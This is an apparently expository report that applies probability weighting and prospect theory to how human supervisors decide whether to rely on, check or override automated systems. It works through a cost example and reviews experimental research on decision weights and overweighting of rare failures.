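# Probability weighting and the decision to trust or override automated systems

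## The decision to rely on a system, check it or override it

Probability weighting is the tendency of people choosing under risk to give an outcome more or less weight than its probability warrants. Economists have looked for it in bets on horse races and in car and home insurance, where people may give too much weight to a small chance of a large gain or loss. Anyone who oversees an automated system that nearly always works also faces a small chance of a large loss. A doctor can accept what an AI model has found in a scan, look at the scan again, or reject the finding and rely on her own reading. Looking again takes a little effort every time, but it may catch one of the few errors that would do great harm if she accepted them.

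In this report, a supervisor is the person who can let a system act, check it or override it. Supervisors sometimes rely on a system too much and sometimes too little. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes pilots who failed to take over while the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. It also mentions paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost some of the benefit. Which error a supervisor makes seems to depend partly on how they learned the system's failure rate. People who read the rate as a number tend to act as if failure were more likely than it is, while people who learn it by using the system tend to act as if failure were less likely than it is.

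An accident doesn't prove that the decision before it was bad. Supervisors who sensibly skip checks will occasionally encounter failures. Judging the decision requires a standard that doesn't depend on a single outcome.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that a run of the system fails, *L* the loss if nobody catches the failure, and *c* the cost of checking. Assume for the moment that a check always catches a failure in time to prevent the loss. Checking then costs *c* for certain, and skipping the check costs *p* × *L* on average. A supervisor who wants the lowest average cost should check when

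*p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently when *p* > *c* / *L*.

Suppose a check costs $5 and an uncaught failure costs $2,000. Checking is worth the money if the system fails more than once in 400 runs (5/2,000). System A fails once in 1,000 runs, so an unchecked run carries an expected loss of $2, and the supervisor should not check it. System B fails once in 100 runs, so its expected loss is $20 a run, and the supervisor should check every run. Checking 1,000 runs would cost $5,000 and prevent, on average, one $2,000 loss with System A and ten with System B.

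System B is worth checking and System A is not, even though most people would call both failure rates small. Checking System A wastes $3 a run, while leaving System B unchecked wastes $15.

Often the supervisor knows something about the particular run as well, such as a figure that looks odd. Signal detection theory, the standard account of how an observer tells a rare signal from background noise, extends the rule to cover this. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the formula for the best cutoff:

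β = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [(value of leaving a sound run alone − value of a false alarm) / (value of catching a failure − value of missing one)].

Here β is the likelihood ratio at which the supervisor should act, or how many times as likely the evidence must be under a failure as under a sound run. With the dollar figures above, the four values are 0, −5, −5 and −2,000. The cutoff for System A is about 2.5, so the supervisor should check a run only when the evidence is at least two and a half times as likely under a failure. For System B the cutoff is about 0.25, so the supervisor should check by default and skip the check only when the evidence is at least four times as likely under a sound run.

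The simple rule ignores, among other things, that checks miss some failures. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, derived an expected-value criterion for whether a person or a machine should detect failures, which requires the miss rate and false-alarm rate of both. If a check catches only a fraction *h* of failures, the rule becomes *p* × *h* × *L* > *c*. For System B, the $5 check is still worthwhile if the supervisor catches half the failures, but not if they catch fewer than one in four. False alarms further reduce the value of checking, because each one may replace a correct output with a wrong one.

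The cost of a check also varies, because a supervisor with six other screens to watch neglects more work to make it than one with an idle afternoon. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, cite earlier reviews in which mental overload and the difficulty of verifying what the automation did made undue reliance more likely. If a check on System B really costs more than $20 in neglected work, the supervisor is right to skip it.

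Douer and Meyer argue that when a system's abilities greatly exceed the supervisor's, the supervisor contributes little to the outcome, even where the formal rules assign a person a major role. But the supervisor may still be blamed for a failure. If an uncaught failure of System A would cost the supervisor more than $3,000 in personal terms, on top of the employer's $2,000, checking every run makes sense for the supervisor but is a waste for the employer.

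Finally, the supervisor may not know *p*. If they think the machine is equally likely to be System A or System B, they should use the average failure rate of 0.55 per cent. The expected loss is then $11, so they should check. The result of the check also helps them learn which system they have, a benefit the rule does not count.

### Reliance, compliance and override

Reliance means letting the system act, or following its advice, without an independent check. Overriding means stopping the system's action, or replacing its action or advice with one's own. Compliance means acting on an alarm or warning. Researchers who study alarms use "reliance" more narrowly. Douer and Meyer, following earlier work by Meyer, use it for the operator's response when no alarm sounds, which is to carry on with other tasks. The narrower sense is useful because different factors affect how operators respond to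 alarms and to their absence. An operator may respond to every alarm but never check the panel when no alarm sounds.

Lee and See distinguish reliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which they treat as an attitude. An operator may trust a machine and still not use it because there isn't time to engage it or because doing so isn't worth the effort. They also warn that reliance is usually a matter of degree. For example, a supervisor who checks one run in ten is relying on the system for the other nine.

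Reliance is harder to measure than to define. If the supervisor and the system agree, nobody can tell from the final decision whether the supervisor relied on the system or just reached the same answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), an experimental paper on AI advice, therefore counts only the cases where it has a person's initial decision on record and the advice contradicts that decision.

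### Relying too much and too little

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the two errors their usual names, misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to failures of monitoring. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, which they blamed largely on false alarms. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) defined both terms by reference to a rational decision maker. In their account, misuse is relying on an aid when ignoring it would bring a better result, and disuse is ignoring an aid when relying on it would. In the running example, leaving System B unchecked is misuse and checking every run of System A is disuse.

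Dzindolet and colleagues report experiments that produced both misuse and disuse of automation. Students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each shown for three-quarters of a second, and said whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. In one study, participants saw an automated detector's result before they answered. They erred on 27 per cent of the slides that the detector got wrong and on 13 per cent of those it got right, which the researchers took as a sign that misuse outweighed disuse. In other studies, participants saw the detector's result only after answering, and at the end they chose whether their own answers or the detector's would earn them cafeteria coupons. Of those who had learned that the detector did far better than they had, 81 per cent still chose their own answers.

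The coupon result is the stronger of the two, because those students knew the scores and picked the option with the lower expected payment. The 27 per cent figure is harder to interpret. A slide that a contrast detector gets wrong may well be hard for people too, so some of the extra errors could have happened even if nobody had deferred to the machine.

A more serious problem with scoring people this way is that it relies on hindsight. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the common definition of appropriate reliance, under which a person should accept the AI's recommendation when it is correct and reject it when it is wrong. A supervisor who follows the cost rule with System A will accept the one bad output in a thousand, and the common definition would count that as over-reliance. The definition can also lead to contradictory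 conclusions from the same data. When people working with an AI do better than they would alone but worse than the AI would alone, they seem to have relied on it too little, yet several studies of such teams traced most of the lost performance to people accepting bad recommendations.

Guo and colleagues instead look at cases where the person and the AI disagree, and compare how often people follow the AI with how often an ideally rational decision maker would follow it given the same information. They express the shortfall as lost payoff and divide it into two parts. One part comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall. The other, called discrimination loss, comes from following it on the wrong occasions. A supervisor who checks the right number of runs but picks the sound ones would have a large discrimination loss, even though the overall rate of checking is right.

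### Belief, weight and value

A supervisor who departs from the benchmark by overriding or checking every run of System A could have any of three reasons. The supervisor may misjudge the failure rate, give that probability a distorted weight, or value the loss at something other than its face value. A modified cost rule includes all three. The supervisor checks when *w*(*q*) × *V* > *c*, where *q* is the failure rate the supervisor believes in, *w*(*q*) is the decision weight, meaning the influence that this probability has on the choice, and *V* is what the loss is worth to the supervisor in dollars. This is the same as the original rule when beliefs are accurate, weights are undistorted and the loss is taken at its face value.

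| What is off | Checks System A needlessly | Leaves System B unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Thinks it fails more than once in 400 runs | Thinks it fails less than once in 400 runs |
| Decision weight | Knows the rate is 1 in 1,000, chooses as if it were above 1 in 400 | Knows the rate is 1 in 100, chooses as if it were below 1 in 400 |
| Value | Treats the $2,000 loss as worse than $5,000 | Treats the $2,000 loss as lighter than $500 |

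People overestimate the probability of a failure when they believe it is higher than it is, and overweight it when they choose as if it were higher than they know or believe it to be. Better figures should therefore help a supervisor who overestimates, but they will do much less for one who already has the right figure and overweights it. The supervisor who counts the loss at $5,000 may have made no mistake, if blame or a lost customer really does add that much.

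In *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002) attribute misuse and disuse to operators who don't realise they have a choice, misjudge how good the options are, or knowingly take the worse one. A distorted decision weight doesn't fit neatly into these categories, because the operator has the probability right and may not think of the choice as the worse one.

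We can observe only the product of weight and value in people's choices. Someone who checks System A has inflated that product by a factor of at least two and a half, but we can't tell from the checking whether they inflated the weight or the value. *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2013) proves a version of this for insurance. If customers face a 3 per cent chance of a loss and buy cover as if it were 7 per cent, they may believe it is 7 per cent, or they may know it is 3 per cent and weight it like 7. When only one kind of loss can happen, a model of misperception and a model of probability weighting are "indistinguishable".

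Barseghyan and colleagues do find a way to tell probability weighting from mistaken beliefs, but it requires a choice involving more than one possible loss. In the current version of the theory, the weight on a loss depends on whether it is the worst possible outcome or a lesser one. So they imagine customers who insure against two losses and choose a deductible (the part of a loss the customer pays) for each. Changing the deductibles can change which loss is worse, which shifts the decision weights of a person who weights probabilities but doesn't affect the beliefs of a person who has the probabilities wrong. In simulations with 5,000 customers, those who weighted probabilities tended to pick matching deductibles, with a correlation of 0.70 between the two choices, compared with 0.05 for those with mistaken beliefs. These customers were simulated, and the method doesn't carry over to the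 simplest cases of supervision, where the system either works or fails in one way and the supervisor faces a single loss.

Private information also makes it harder to tell whether an override was a mistake. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, studies when an outsider can show that doctors, judges or managers make systematic prediction errors, and derives a statistical test that works under certain conditions. Without those conditions, a judge who seems to misjudge a risk may have cared about something else, or may have noticed something in the courtroom that was not recorded in the file. The supervisor who overrides System A may likewise have seen something odd in that run.

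One can also try to work backwards from choices to values. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) uses the example of a government deciding whom to quarantine in an epidemic, and treats its decision rule as evidence of how bad it considers freeing a sick person compared with confining a healthy one. This assumes that the decision maker handles probabilities properly. If a supervisor overweights rare failures, the same method would lead us to conclude, wrongly, that the supervisor is unusually averse to failure.

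Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, recommends the more direct approach of asking people for their probabilities. If a supervisor puts System A's failure rate at one in 1,000 and checks it anyway, a false belief cannot explain the check, but probability weighting or the value placed on the outcomes still could. Laboratory experiments address the same problem by telling subjects the probability. Barseghyan and colleagues hold that a subject who hears "3 per cent" and acts as if the risk were 7 per cent cannot have misperceived it. That is right as long as the subject believes the number, but a supervisor who reads "one failure in 1,000" in a vendor's brochure may assume that the true rate is higher.

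## How stated probabilities become decision weights

Suppose a supervisor reads that System A fails once in 1,000 runs, and believes it. The $5 check still costs more than the $2 it saves on average. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, can justify checking anyway. A person assigns each outcome a utility, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each option and picks the option with the highest total. Utility need not be proportional to money, so a supervisor who considers a $2,000 loss more than 1,000 times as bad as a $5 one has a reason to check. But the theory uses probabilities unchanged, so a one-in-1,000 failure gets a weight of 0.001 however much the supervisor dreads it.

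### Choices that expected utility cannot explain

Many people buy both insurance and lottery tickets, although both cost more than they pay out on average. If each extra dollar is worth slightly less than the one before, buying insurance can be sensible, but buying a lottery ticket can't. Economists can reconcile both purchases with expected utility by assuming a utility curve that makes people risk-averse over some ranges of wealth and risk-seeking over others. But no utility curve can explain why people reverse their preference between the same two prizes.

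Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, produced such reversals with short hypothetical questions. In one, 80 per cent of respondents preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for sure to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. In another, 65 per cent preferred a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. The second question is the first with both chances divided by four. Under expected utility, the first answer means that u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.2 × u(4,000), but the second answer implies the reverse, so no utility function fits both. Kahneman and Tversky called the extra weight people give to a sure outcome the certainty effect.

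They also asked about chances as small as System A's failure rate:

| Long shot | Alternative | Chose the long shot | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% chance of winning 6,000 | 0.2% chance of winning 3,000 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.1% chance of winning 5,000 | Winning 5 for sure | 72% | 28% |
| 0.1% chance of losing 5,000 | Losing 5 for sure | 17% | 83% |

When the chances of winning 6,000 and 3,000 were 45 and 90 per cent, 86 per cent of respondents chose the smaller prize. When the chances fell to 0.1 and 0.2 per cent, the smaller prize was still twice as likely, but most people chose the larger one. In the other two questions, the options had equal expected values, and most people chose the equivalent of a lottery ticket in one and of insurance in the other.

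The question about losses is similar to the supervisor's choice over System A, because both set a small certain cost against a one-in-1,000 chance of a large loss. But the respondents could avoid the risk at a fair price, while the $5 check costs two and a half times the expected loss. The 83 per cent result therefore shows that most respondents would pay a fair price to avoid the risk, but not how much more they would pay.

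Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put the 1979 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries, adjusting the sums to local currencies and incomes. Their results matched the original on 94 per cent of the problems and on 12 of the 13 comparisons between problems, although most of the effects were smaller. The certainty effect appeared in every country. The contrast between the last two rows of the table, which is the closest to a supervisor's situation, was among the weaker findings, with a significant result in only 63 per cent of the countries.

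### The weighting function and the fourfold pattern

To explain these choices, Kahneman and Tversky replaced the probability in the sum with a decision weight. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) revised the idea into cumulative prospect theory, now the usual version. In this theory, people value gains and losses relative to a reference point instead of total wealth, and they multiply each value by a weight derived from a probability weighting function, w(p).

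To measure the function they recruited 25 graduate students for three one-hour sessions each. A computer showed a gamble, such as a 25 per cent chance of $150 and a 75 per cent chance of $50, next to seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second set of seven amounts then narrowed down the sum that the student considered as good as the gamble. These are the median answers for four of the gambles:

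| | 5% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Winning $100 | As good as $14 for sure (expected value $5) | As good as $78 for sure (expected value $95) |
| Losing $100 | As bad as losing $8 for sure (expected loss $5) | As bad as losing $84 for sure (expected loss $95) |

People seek risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and avoid it when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman call this the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes. Someone who supervises a reliable system faces an unlikely loss, and in that situation the median student in their study would pay $8 to avoid an expected loss of $5.

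The full pattern held for 22 of the 25 students. The other three departed from it in the lower left cell, where they took the risk in most of their choices. People like them may well not check a system that rarely fails, even when they should.

The students were paid a flat $25, so careless answers did not reduce their pay. Tversky and Kahneman respond by citing an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata, in which students in Beijing could earn about three times their normal monthly income in a single session. Even at those stakes, the Beijing students on average priced a 5 per cent chance of a prize at three times its expected value. This result answers the worry about careless choices fairly well for gains, but less well for losses. The experiment also asked for selling prices, which tend to be higher than values inferred from choices.

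Tversky and Kahneman fitted their students' answers with the function

w(p) = *p*^γ / [*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ]^(1/γ).

If γ equals 1, the weight equals the probability. If γ is below 1, the weight is higher than the probability when the probability is low, and lower when it is moderate or high. The median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses (written as δ in the paper). At 0.69, a 5 per cent chance gets a weight of 0.11, an even chance 0.45 and a 95 per cent chance 0.85.

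The probability weighting curve is steep near both ends and fairly flat between them. In *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights*, Tversky and Wakker (1995) describe this steepness as an event having more impact when it makes an impossibility possible, or a possibility certain, than when it only makes a possibility more or less likely. For a supervisor, the difference between a system that never fails and one that fails once in 1,000 runs would then matter far more than the equal difference between failure rates of 30 and 30.1 per cent. Psychologists explain the curve's shape in several ways, and it looks less like an error under some of these explanations than under others.

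### Why the weights are cumulative

The 1979 theory weighted the probability of each outcome separately, which can favour the worse of two systems when the better one can fail in many ways. Suppose System B's 1 per cent failure rate comes from ten distinct faults, each with a 0.1 per cent chance and each costing slightly less than $2,000. The function gives a weight of 0.0084 to a 0.1 per cent chance and 0.040 to a 1 per cent chance. The ten faults together therefore get a weight of 0.084, about twice that of a single fault with a 1 per cent chance. A supervisor who weighted each fault separately would prefer a system with one fault costing the full $2,000, even though it fails just as often and every failure costs more. Economists call this a violation of stochastic dominance, and many are reluctant to accept a theory that permits it.

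The cumulative version avoids the problem by ranking the losses. The worst loss gets the weight of its own probability. Each lesser loss gets the weight of the chance of losing at least that much, minus the weight of the chance of losing more. The ten faults then have a combined weight of 0.040, the same as a single fault with a 1 per cent probability.

Ranking also means that the same probability can carry different weights. Take a system with a 0.1 per cent chance of losing $2,000 and a 0.9 per cent chance of losing $200. The large loss gets a weight of 0.0084, or 8.4 times its probability. The small loss gets the weight for the combined 1 per cent chance of any loss, 0.040, minus 0.0084. That leaves about 0.031, or 3.5 times its probability. So the theory predicts the most overweighting for the rarest and worst failure. The cumulative and separate methods give the same answer when there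 is only one possible loss, as in the running example.

### The weights for System A and System B

For System A, *p* is 0.001 and γ is 0.69. The top of the fraction is 0.001^0.69, or 0.00851. The bottom is (0.00851 + 0.99931)^(1/0.69), or 1.011. Dividing gives a weight of 0.0084.

We first assume that the supervisor's value for money is linear, so a $2,000 loss is exactly 400 times as bad as a $5 one. The possible failure then weighs 0.0084 × $2,000, or about $17, instead of its expected $2. This is more than the $5 cost of checking, so the supervisor checks every run needlessly. For System B, the weight is 0.040 and the failure weighs about $79 instead of $20. The supervisor is right to check that system, because even the expected $20 loss exceeds $5, but still gives the failure too much weight. On this curve, checking seems worthwhile for any system that fails more than about once in 5,900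 runs, whereas the limit under the cost rule is one in 400.

Tversky and Kahneman's value function isn't linear, though. They estimated that the value of a sum grows with its 0.88th power, so the first few dollars of a loss hurt more than the later ones. The $5 check counts as 5^0.88, or 4.1, and the $2,000 loss as 2,000^0.88, or 803. With a weight of 0.0084, the possible failure counts as 6.8. That is more than 4.1, so the supervisor still checks, but would now pay no more than about $8.80 to do so.

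If the supervisor weighted the failure by its stated probability of 0.001, it would count for only 0.8 on the same scale, and the supervisor would pay at most 78 cents for a check. The curved value function alone discourages checking, and only overweighting the probability reverses the decision.

Tversky and Kahneman also found that people weigh a loss about 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain. If the supervisor sees the $5 cost of checking as a loss, this loss aversion doesn't affect the decision, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison. But some supervisors may regard checking as the normal procedure and a skipped check as $5 saved. The likely gain from skipping is then worth about 4, while the small chance of a loss counts for about 15 against it, so the decision to check is no longer close.

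Tversky and Kahneman vouch for the formula only between 5 and 95 per cent, and all these figures apply it well outside that range. The lowest probability they tried was 1 per cent, which is also System B's failure rate, and the answers there were uneven. The median student considered a 1 per cent chance of losing $200 as bad as losing $3 for sure, or one and a half times the expected loss. For a 1 per cent chance of losing $400, the answer was $14, or three and a half times the expected loss. The fitted functions would give about $5 and $10. The students overweighted the chance in both cases, so I trust the direction of the System A result more than the $17 figure.

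### Other curves and other people

Economists have proposed several other formulas for the curve. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, starts from a pattern of choices and derives the formula from it. Imagine someone who finds $10,000 for sure exactly as good as a one-in-two chance of $30,000. When the $10,000 itself becomes a one-in-two chance, expected utility requires the matching chance of $30,000 to be one in four, but this person settles for one in six. Prelec assumes that such a pattern survives when every win has to happen twice in a row. If the same person finds some other sum *x* for sure as good as a one-in-four chance of $30,000, then a one-in-four chance of *x* must be as good as a one-in-36 chance of $30,000. Together with some more technical conditions, this leads to

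w(p) = exp[−(−ln *p*)^α], with α between 0 and 1.

The smaller the parameter α, the more the curve departs from a straight line. Whatever α is, the curve crosses the diagonal at 1/e, or about 37 per cent, so people overweight smaller chances and underweight larger ones. A second version multiplies (−ln *p*)^α by another parameter, β, which moves the crossing point. A larger β lowers the whole curve. *An experimental test of reduction invariance* (Aydogan, Bleichrodt and Gao, 2016) tested a simpler condition that leads to the same family of curves, and the data supported that condition.

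Gonzalez and Wu (1999), in *On the Shape of the Probability Weighting Function*, use a form that gives each of two traits its own parameter:

w(p) = δ*p*^γ / [δ*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ].

Here γ measures how sharply a person distinguishes one probability from another, and δ measures how much weight they give to probabilities overall. Two supervisors with the same γ could respond equally weakly to a change in the failure rate, while the one with the higher δ gives failure more weight at every rate.

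The three formulas nearly agree in the middle of the range but diverge at the low end. The table uses Tversky and Kahneman's median for losses, Prelec's illustrative α of 0.65 for small chances, and Gonzalez and Wu's median estimates for gains (δ = 0.77, γ = 0.44).

| Stated probability | Tversky and Kahneman | Prelec | Gonzalez and Wu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
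| 0.01 | 0.040 | 0.067 | 0.093 |
| 0.001 | 0.0084 | 0.030 | 0.036 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00007 | 0.0040 | 0.0018 |

If value is linear, the supervisor treats System A's expected loss of $2 as $17 under the first curve, about $60 under the second and about $71 under the third. The supervisor checks needlessly under all three, but the size of the distortion depends heavily on the formula.

Estimates also vary between studies that use the same formula. For gains, Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61, Camerer and Ho obtained 0.56 from several earlier studies, and Wu and Gonzalez reported 0.71 in 1996. As γ rises from 0.56 to 0.71, the weight on a one-in-1,000 chance falls from 0.020 to 0.007.

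Individuals differ much more. Among Gonzalez and Wu's ten participants, γ ranged from about 0.15, which means nearly ignoring differences in probability, to about 0.9, which means taking probabilities nearly at face value. With Tversky and Kahneman's formula and linear value, a supervisor checks System A needlessly if their γ is below about 0.87. With the curved value function, the limit is about 0.76. The median of 0.69 is below both limits, but close enough to the second that supervisors would differ in whether they check needlessly.

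A supervisor's general caution may not help much in predicting whether they will trust or override an automated system. Tversky and Kahneman found almost no correlation between students' answers on unlikely losses and their answers on likely ones. Some of the variation is also noise, since students' answers to the same gamble in different sessions correlated at only 0.55 on average.

### Very small probabilities

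Kahneman and Tversky warned in 1979 that people may either ignore highly unlikely events or exaggerate them. They repeated the warning in 1992 and added that the weighting function is not "well-behaved" near its ends. A smooth curve can't represent both reactions, because it assigns one weight to each probability.

*Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993) reports both reactions in the same experiment. Subjects bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss, at probabilities from 1 to 90 per cent. The average bid was near the expected loss at every probability except the lowest. At 1 per cent, where the expected loss was 4 cents, some subjects bid nothing and others bid far more than 4 cents. The researchers then raised the loss to $40, still at 1 per cent, and saw a similar split that lasted through 50 rounds.

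These results fit the curve poorly in two ways. At the higher probabilities, average bids were close to the expected loss and so show little of the underweighting that the curve implies. The split between subjects who bid nothing and those who bid high also appeared at 1 per cent, which is System B's failure rate. A supervisor who resembles the subjects who bid nothing would leave System B unchecked even when shown its correct failure rate. One who resembles the high bidders might check System A as well.

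A later experiment, *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, used large stakes and very small probabilities. Again, many people would pay nothing for protection, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probability was vague instead of exact, fewer people paid nothing and the others paid more. A precise failure rate may therefore make it easier for some supervisors to dismiss the risk.

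Other research has found neglect to be the more common reaction. In the laboratory studies of *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones, the reverse of what overweighting alone would suggest. The paper considers two explanations. One is a value function in which each further dollar of loss hurts less, like the 0.88 power above. That would lower what people pay for insurance, but not to zero. The other is a threshold below which people refuse to protect themselves at all, which fits the zero bids better.

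Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, suggest that such a threshold arises because finding out the true probability of a rare event takes effort, and people may not bother even when insurance is cheap. This could explain why homeowners go without flood cover. It is less convincing for people who already know the exact probability, and many of those who paid nothing in the large-stakes experiment did know it.

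For failures as rare as one in a million, the fitted curves give very different weights, and none of them allows for people who treat the chance as zero. A system that fails once in a million runs and costs $2 million when it does has an expected loss of $2 a run, as System A does. If value is linear in money, the risk of failure counts as a loss of about $145 a run on Tversky and Kahneman's curve, $3,500 on Gonzalez and Wu's and $8,100 on Prelec's, but a supervisor who ignores the risk gives it no weight.

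The curves also imply different values for the same improvement. If engineers cut the failure rate from two in a million to one in a million, the weight falls by 38 per cent on Tversky and Kahneman's curve but by only 17 per cent on Prelec's. Prelec designed his formula to capture the plausible feeling that two chances in a million are hardly different from one. But a supervisor who treats both chances as zero would not respond to the improvement at all, and choices between gambles at 5 or 50 per cent can't show which supervisors do this.

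## Whether overweighting a rare failure is a mistake

A supervisor who checks System A on every run pays $5 to save an average of $2. The weighting curve describes that choice but doesn't explain it. Psychologists and economists have several explanations for the curve's shape. Under some, the check is a plain error, and under others it is closer to a reasonable habit or a matter of taste.

### Where the extra weight might come from

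Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, traced the probability weighting curve to feelings about the outcome. They asked people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star, and 70 per cent took the cash. When the choice was between a 1 per cent chance of each, 65 per cent preferred the chance of the kiss. In another hypothetical question, the median person would pay $7 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. To avoid the same chances of a $20 fine, the median person would pay $1 and $18. A vivid outcome seems to frighten people as soon as it becomes possible, and raising the probability adds little to the fear.

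A supervisor whose machine could injure a patient might dread a failure rate of one in 1,000 about as much as one in 100. Dread is unpleasant, so spending money to relieve it isn't obviously a mistake. But if a hospital pays for extra checks on the machine for this reason, the benefit is mostly peace of mind for its staff.

Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, offer a less flattering explanation. People are often unsure what a gamble is worth to them, and the less sure they are, the more they drift towards a middling answer. When the two economists asked subjects how certain they were of their own valuations, the uncertain ones responded less to changes in probability. In its simplest form the idea is

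w(p) = λ*p* + (1 − λ)*d*,

where *d* is the middling answer and λ falls as the person becomes less sure. If *d* is one half, a tiny pull is enough to change the decision about System A. With λ at 0.997, the weight on failure rises from 0.001 to 0.0025, the point at which a $5 check seems worth its cost. Leaning on a typical value can be sensible for someone who can't judge precisely, but one half is a terrible guess at the failure rate of a working machine. On this account the needless check is a mistake.

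A third explanation starts from the limits of imagination. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, treat a decision as a handful of mental simulations. Someone who simulated outcomes as often as they really happen would need 51 simulations to turn down Russian roulette 99.99 per cent of the time. To have an even chance of so much as thinking of a one-in-a-million disaster, they would need almost 700,000. So the researchers ask which outcomes a person should imagine when there is time for only a few. The best rule, in their derivation, is to let each outcome come to mind in proportion to

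probability × distance of the outcome from the average,

and then to count the over-represented outcomes for less when adding up.

For System A, a failure is $1,998 from the average and a sound run is $2 from it. The products 0.001 × 1,998 and 0.999 × 2 are equal, so the supervisor imagines a failure half the time. Suppose the supervisor has time to imagine five runs. Using the rule and its correction, the supervisor checks System A needlessly about 19 per cent of the time and checks System B, rightly, about 97 per cent of the time. A supervisor who imagined outcomes at their true frequencies would check System A about 0.5 per cent of the time and System B about 5 per cent. The extra attention to failure wastes about 56 cents a run on System A and saves almost $14 a run on System B.

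To apply the ideal rule, the supervisor must already know the average they are trying to work out. Lieder and colleagues replace that average with a reference point from past experience. Their defence of overweighting applies only to people who have to decide in their heads. A supervisor with a calculator, or a written rule about which systems to check, can do better than one who imagines five runs.

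### The same pattern without any risk

If the curve comes from muddled valuation, it should also appear in choices that involve no risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this with sets of 100 boxes, each containing a sum of money. In the lottery version, the subject received the contents of one box opened at random. In the "mirror" version, the subject received the total from all the boxes divided by 100. Ten boxes of $25 and 90 empty ones are therefore a 10 per cent chance of $25 as a lottery, and exactly $2.50 as a mirror. Subjects chose between the boxes and a list of sure amounts that rose in $1 steps, and the point where they switched showed how much they valued the boxes. They did this for gains, losses and mixtures of the two. Anyone who values a mirror at more or less than its average loses money by doing so.

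The 184 online subjects in the main experiment showed the fourfold pattern with lotteries, and the pattern was 97 per cent as strong with mirrors. Subjects who showed it strongly in lotteries tended to show it strongly in mirrors (correlation 0.62). By Oprea's classification, 82 per cent of subjects showed the pattern in mirrors, and only 14 per cent showed it in lotteries alone. Simplifying the arithmetic changed the results little. Among students paid five times as much, the pattern was weaker in both versions, and it was 82 per cent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries.

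A mirror of System A would be a certain charge of $2 on every run, presented as one box of −$2,000 and 999 empty boxes. A supervisor who paid $5 to avoid that charge would be making a mistake, whatever their attitude to risk. Oprea concludes that much of what economists call probability weighting is a mistake of this kind, caused by the difficulty of valuing something made up of several parts. However, the smallest probability in the experiment was 10 per cent, so extending the result to one failure in 1,000 is a guess.

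Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed the data and attributed the result to a confusing design. Three-quarters of the subjects made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among those who made none, the median subject valued the mirrors at exactly their average and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn reports on the blog Data Colada that about 21 per cent of subjects gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 per cent chance of $25 above a 90 per cent chance of it, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier studies. Careless answers can also produce what looks like the weighting curve. The right answer for the $2.50 mirror is near the bottom of the list, so anyone who clicks in the middle will seem to overvalue it.

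In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu*, Oprea (2025) kept the error-free subjects but looked at their means instead of their medians. The pattern in mirrors reappeared and was statistically significant in every task. Roughly three-quarters of the wrong answers erred in the direction that prospect theory predicts. He also objected to using the comprehension questions to measure confusion, because they were meant to train subjects, who had to correct each wrong answer before going on. The error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first to the last. His shorter *Reply to Data Colada* adds that he designed the mirrors to detect careless, middling answers.

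The medians and the means are compatible because at least half of the careful subjects priced a typical mirror correctly, while a sizeable minority got it wrong, mostly in the same direction. This is decent evidence that some people overweight by mistake, but weak evidence about the typical careful person, who priced the mirrors correctly and still overweighted small chances in the lotteries. The correlation across subjects doesn't settle whether overweighting is a mistake either. Wu (2025), in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, announced a revised version of the critique, which also attributes the correlation to noise, because people who answer carelessly in one half of an experiment probably do so in the other.

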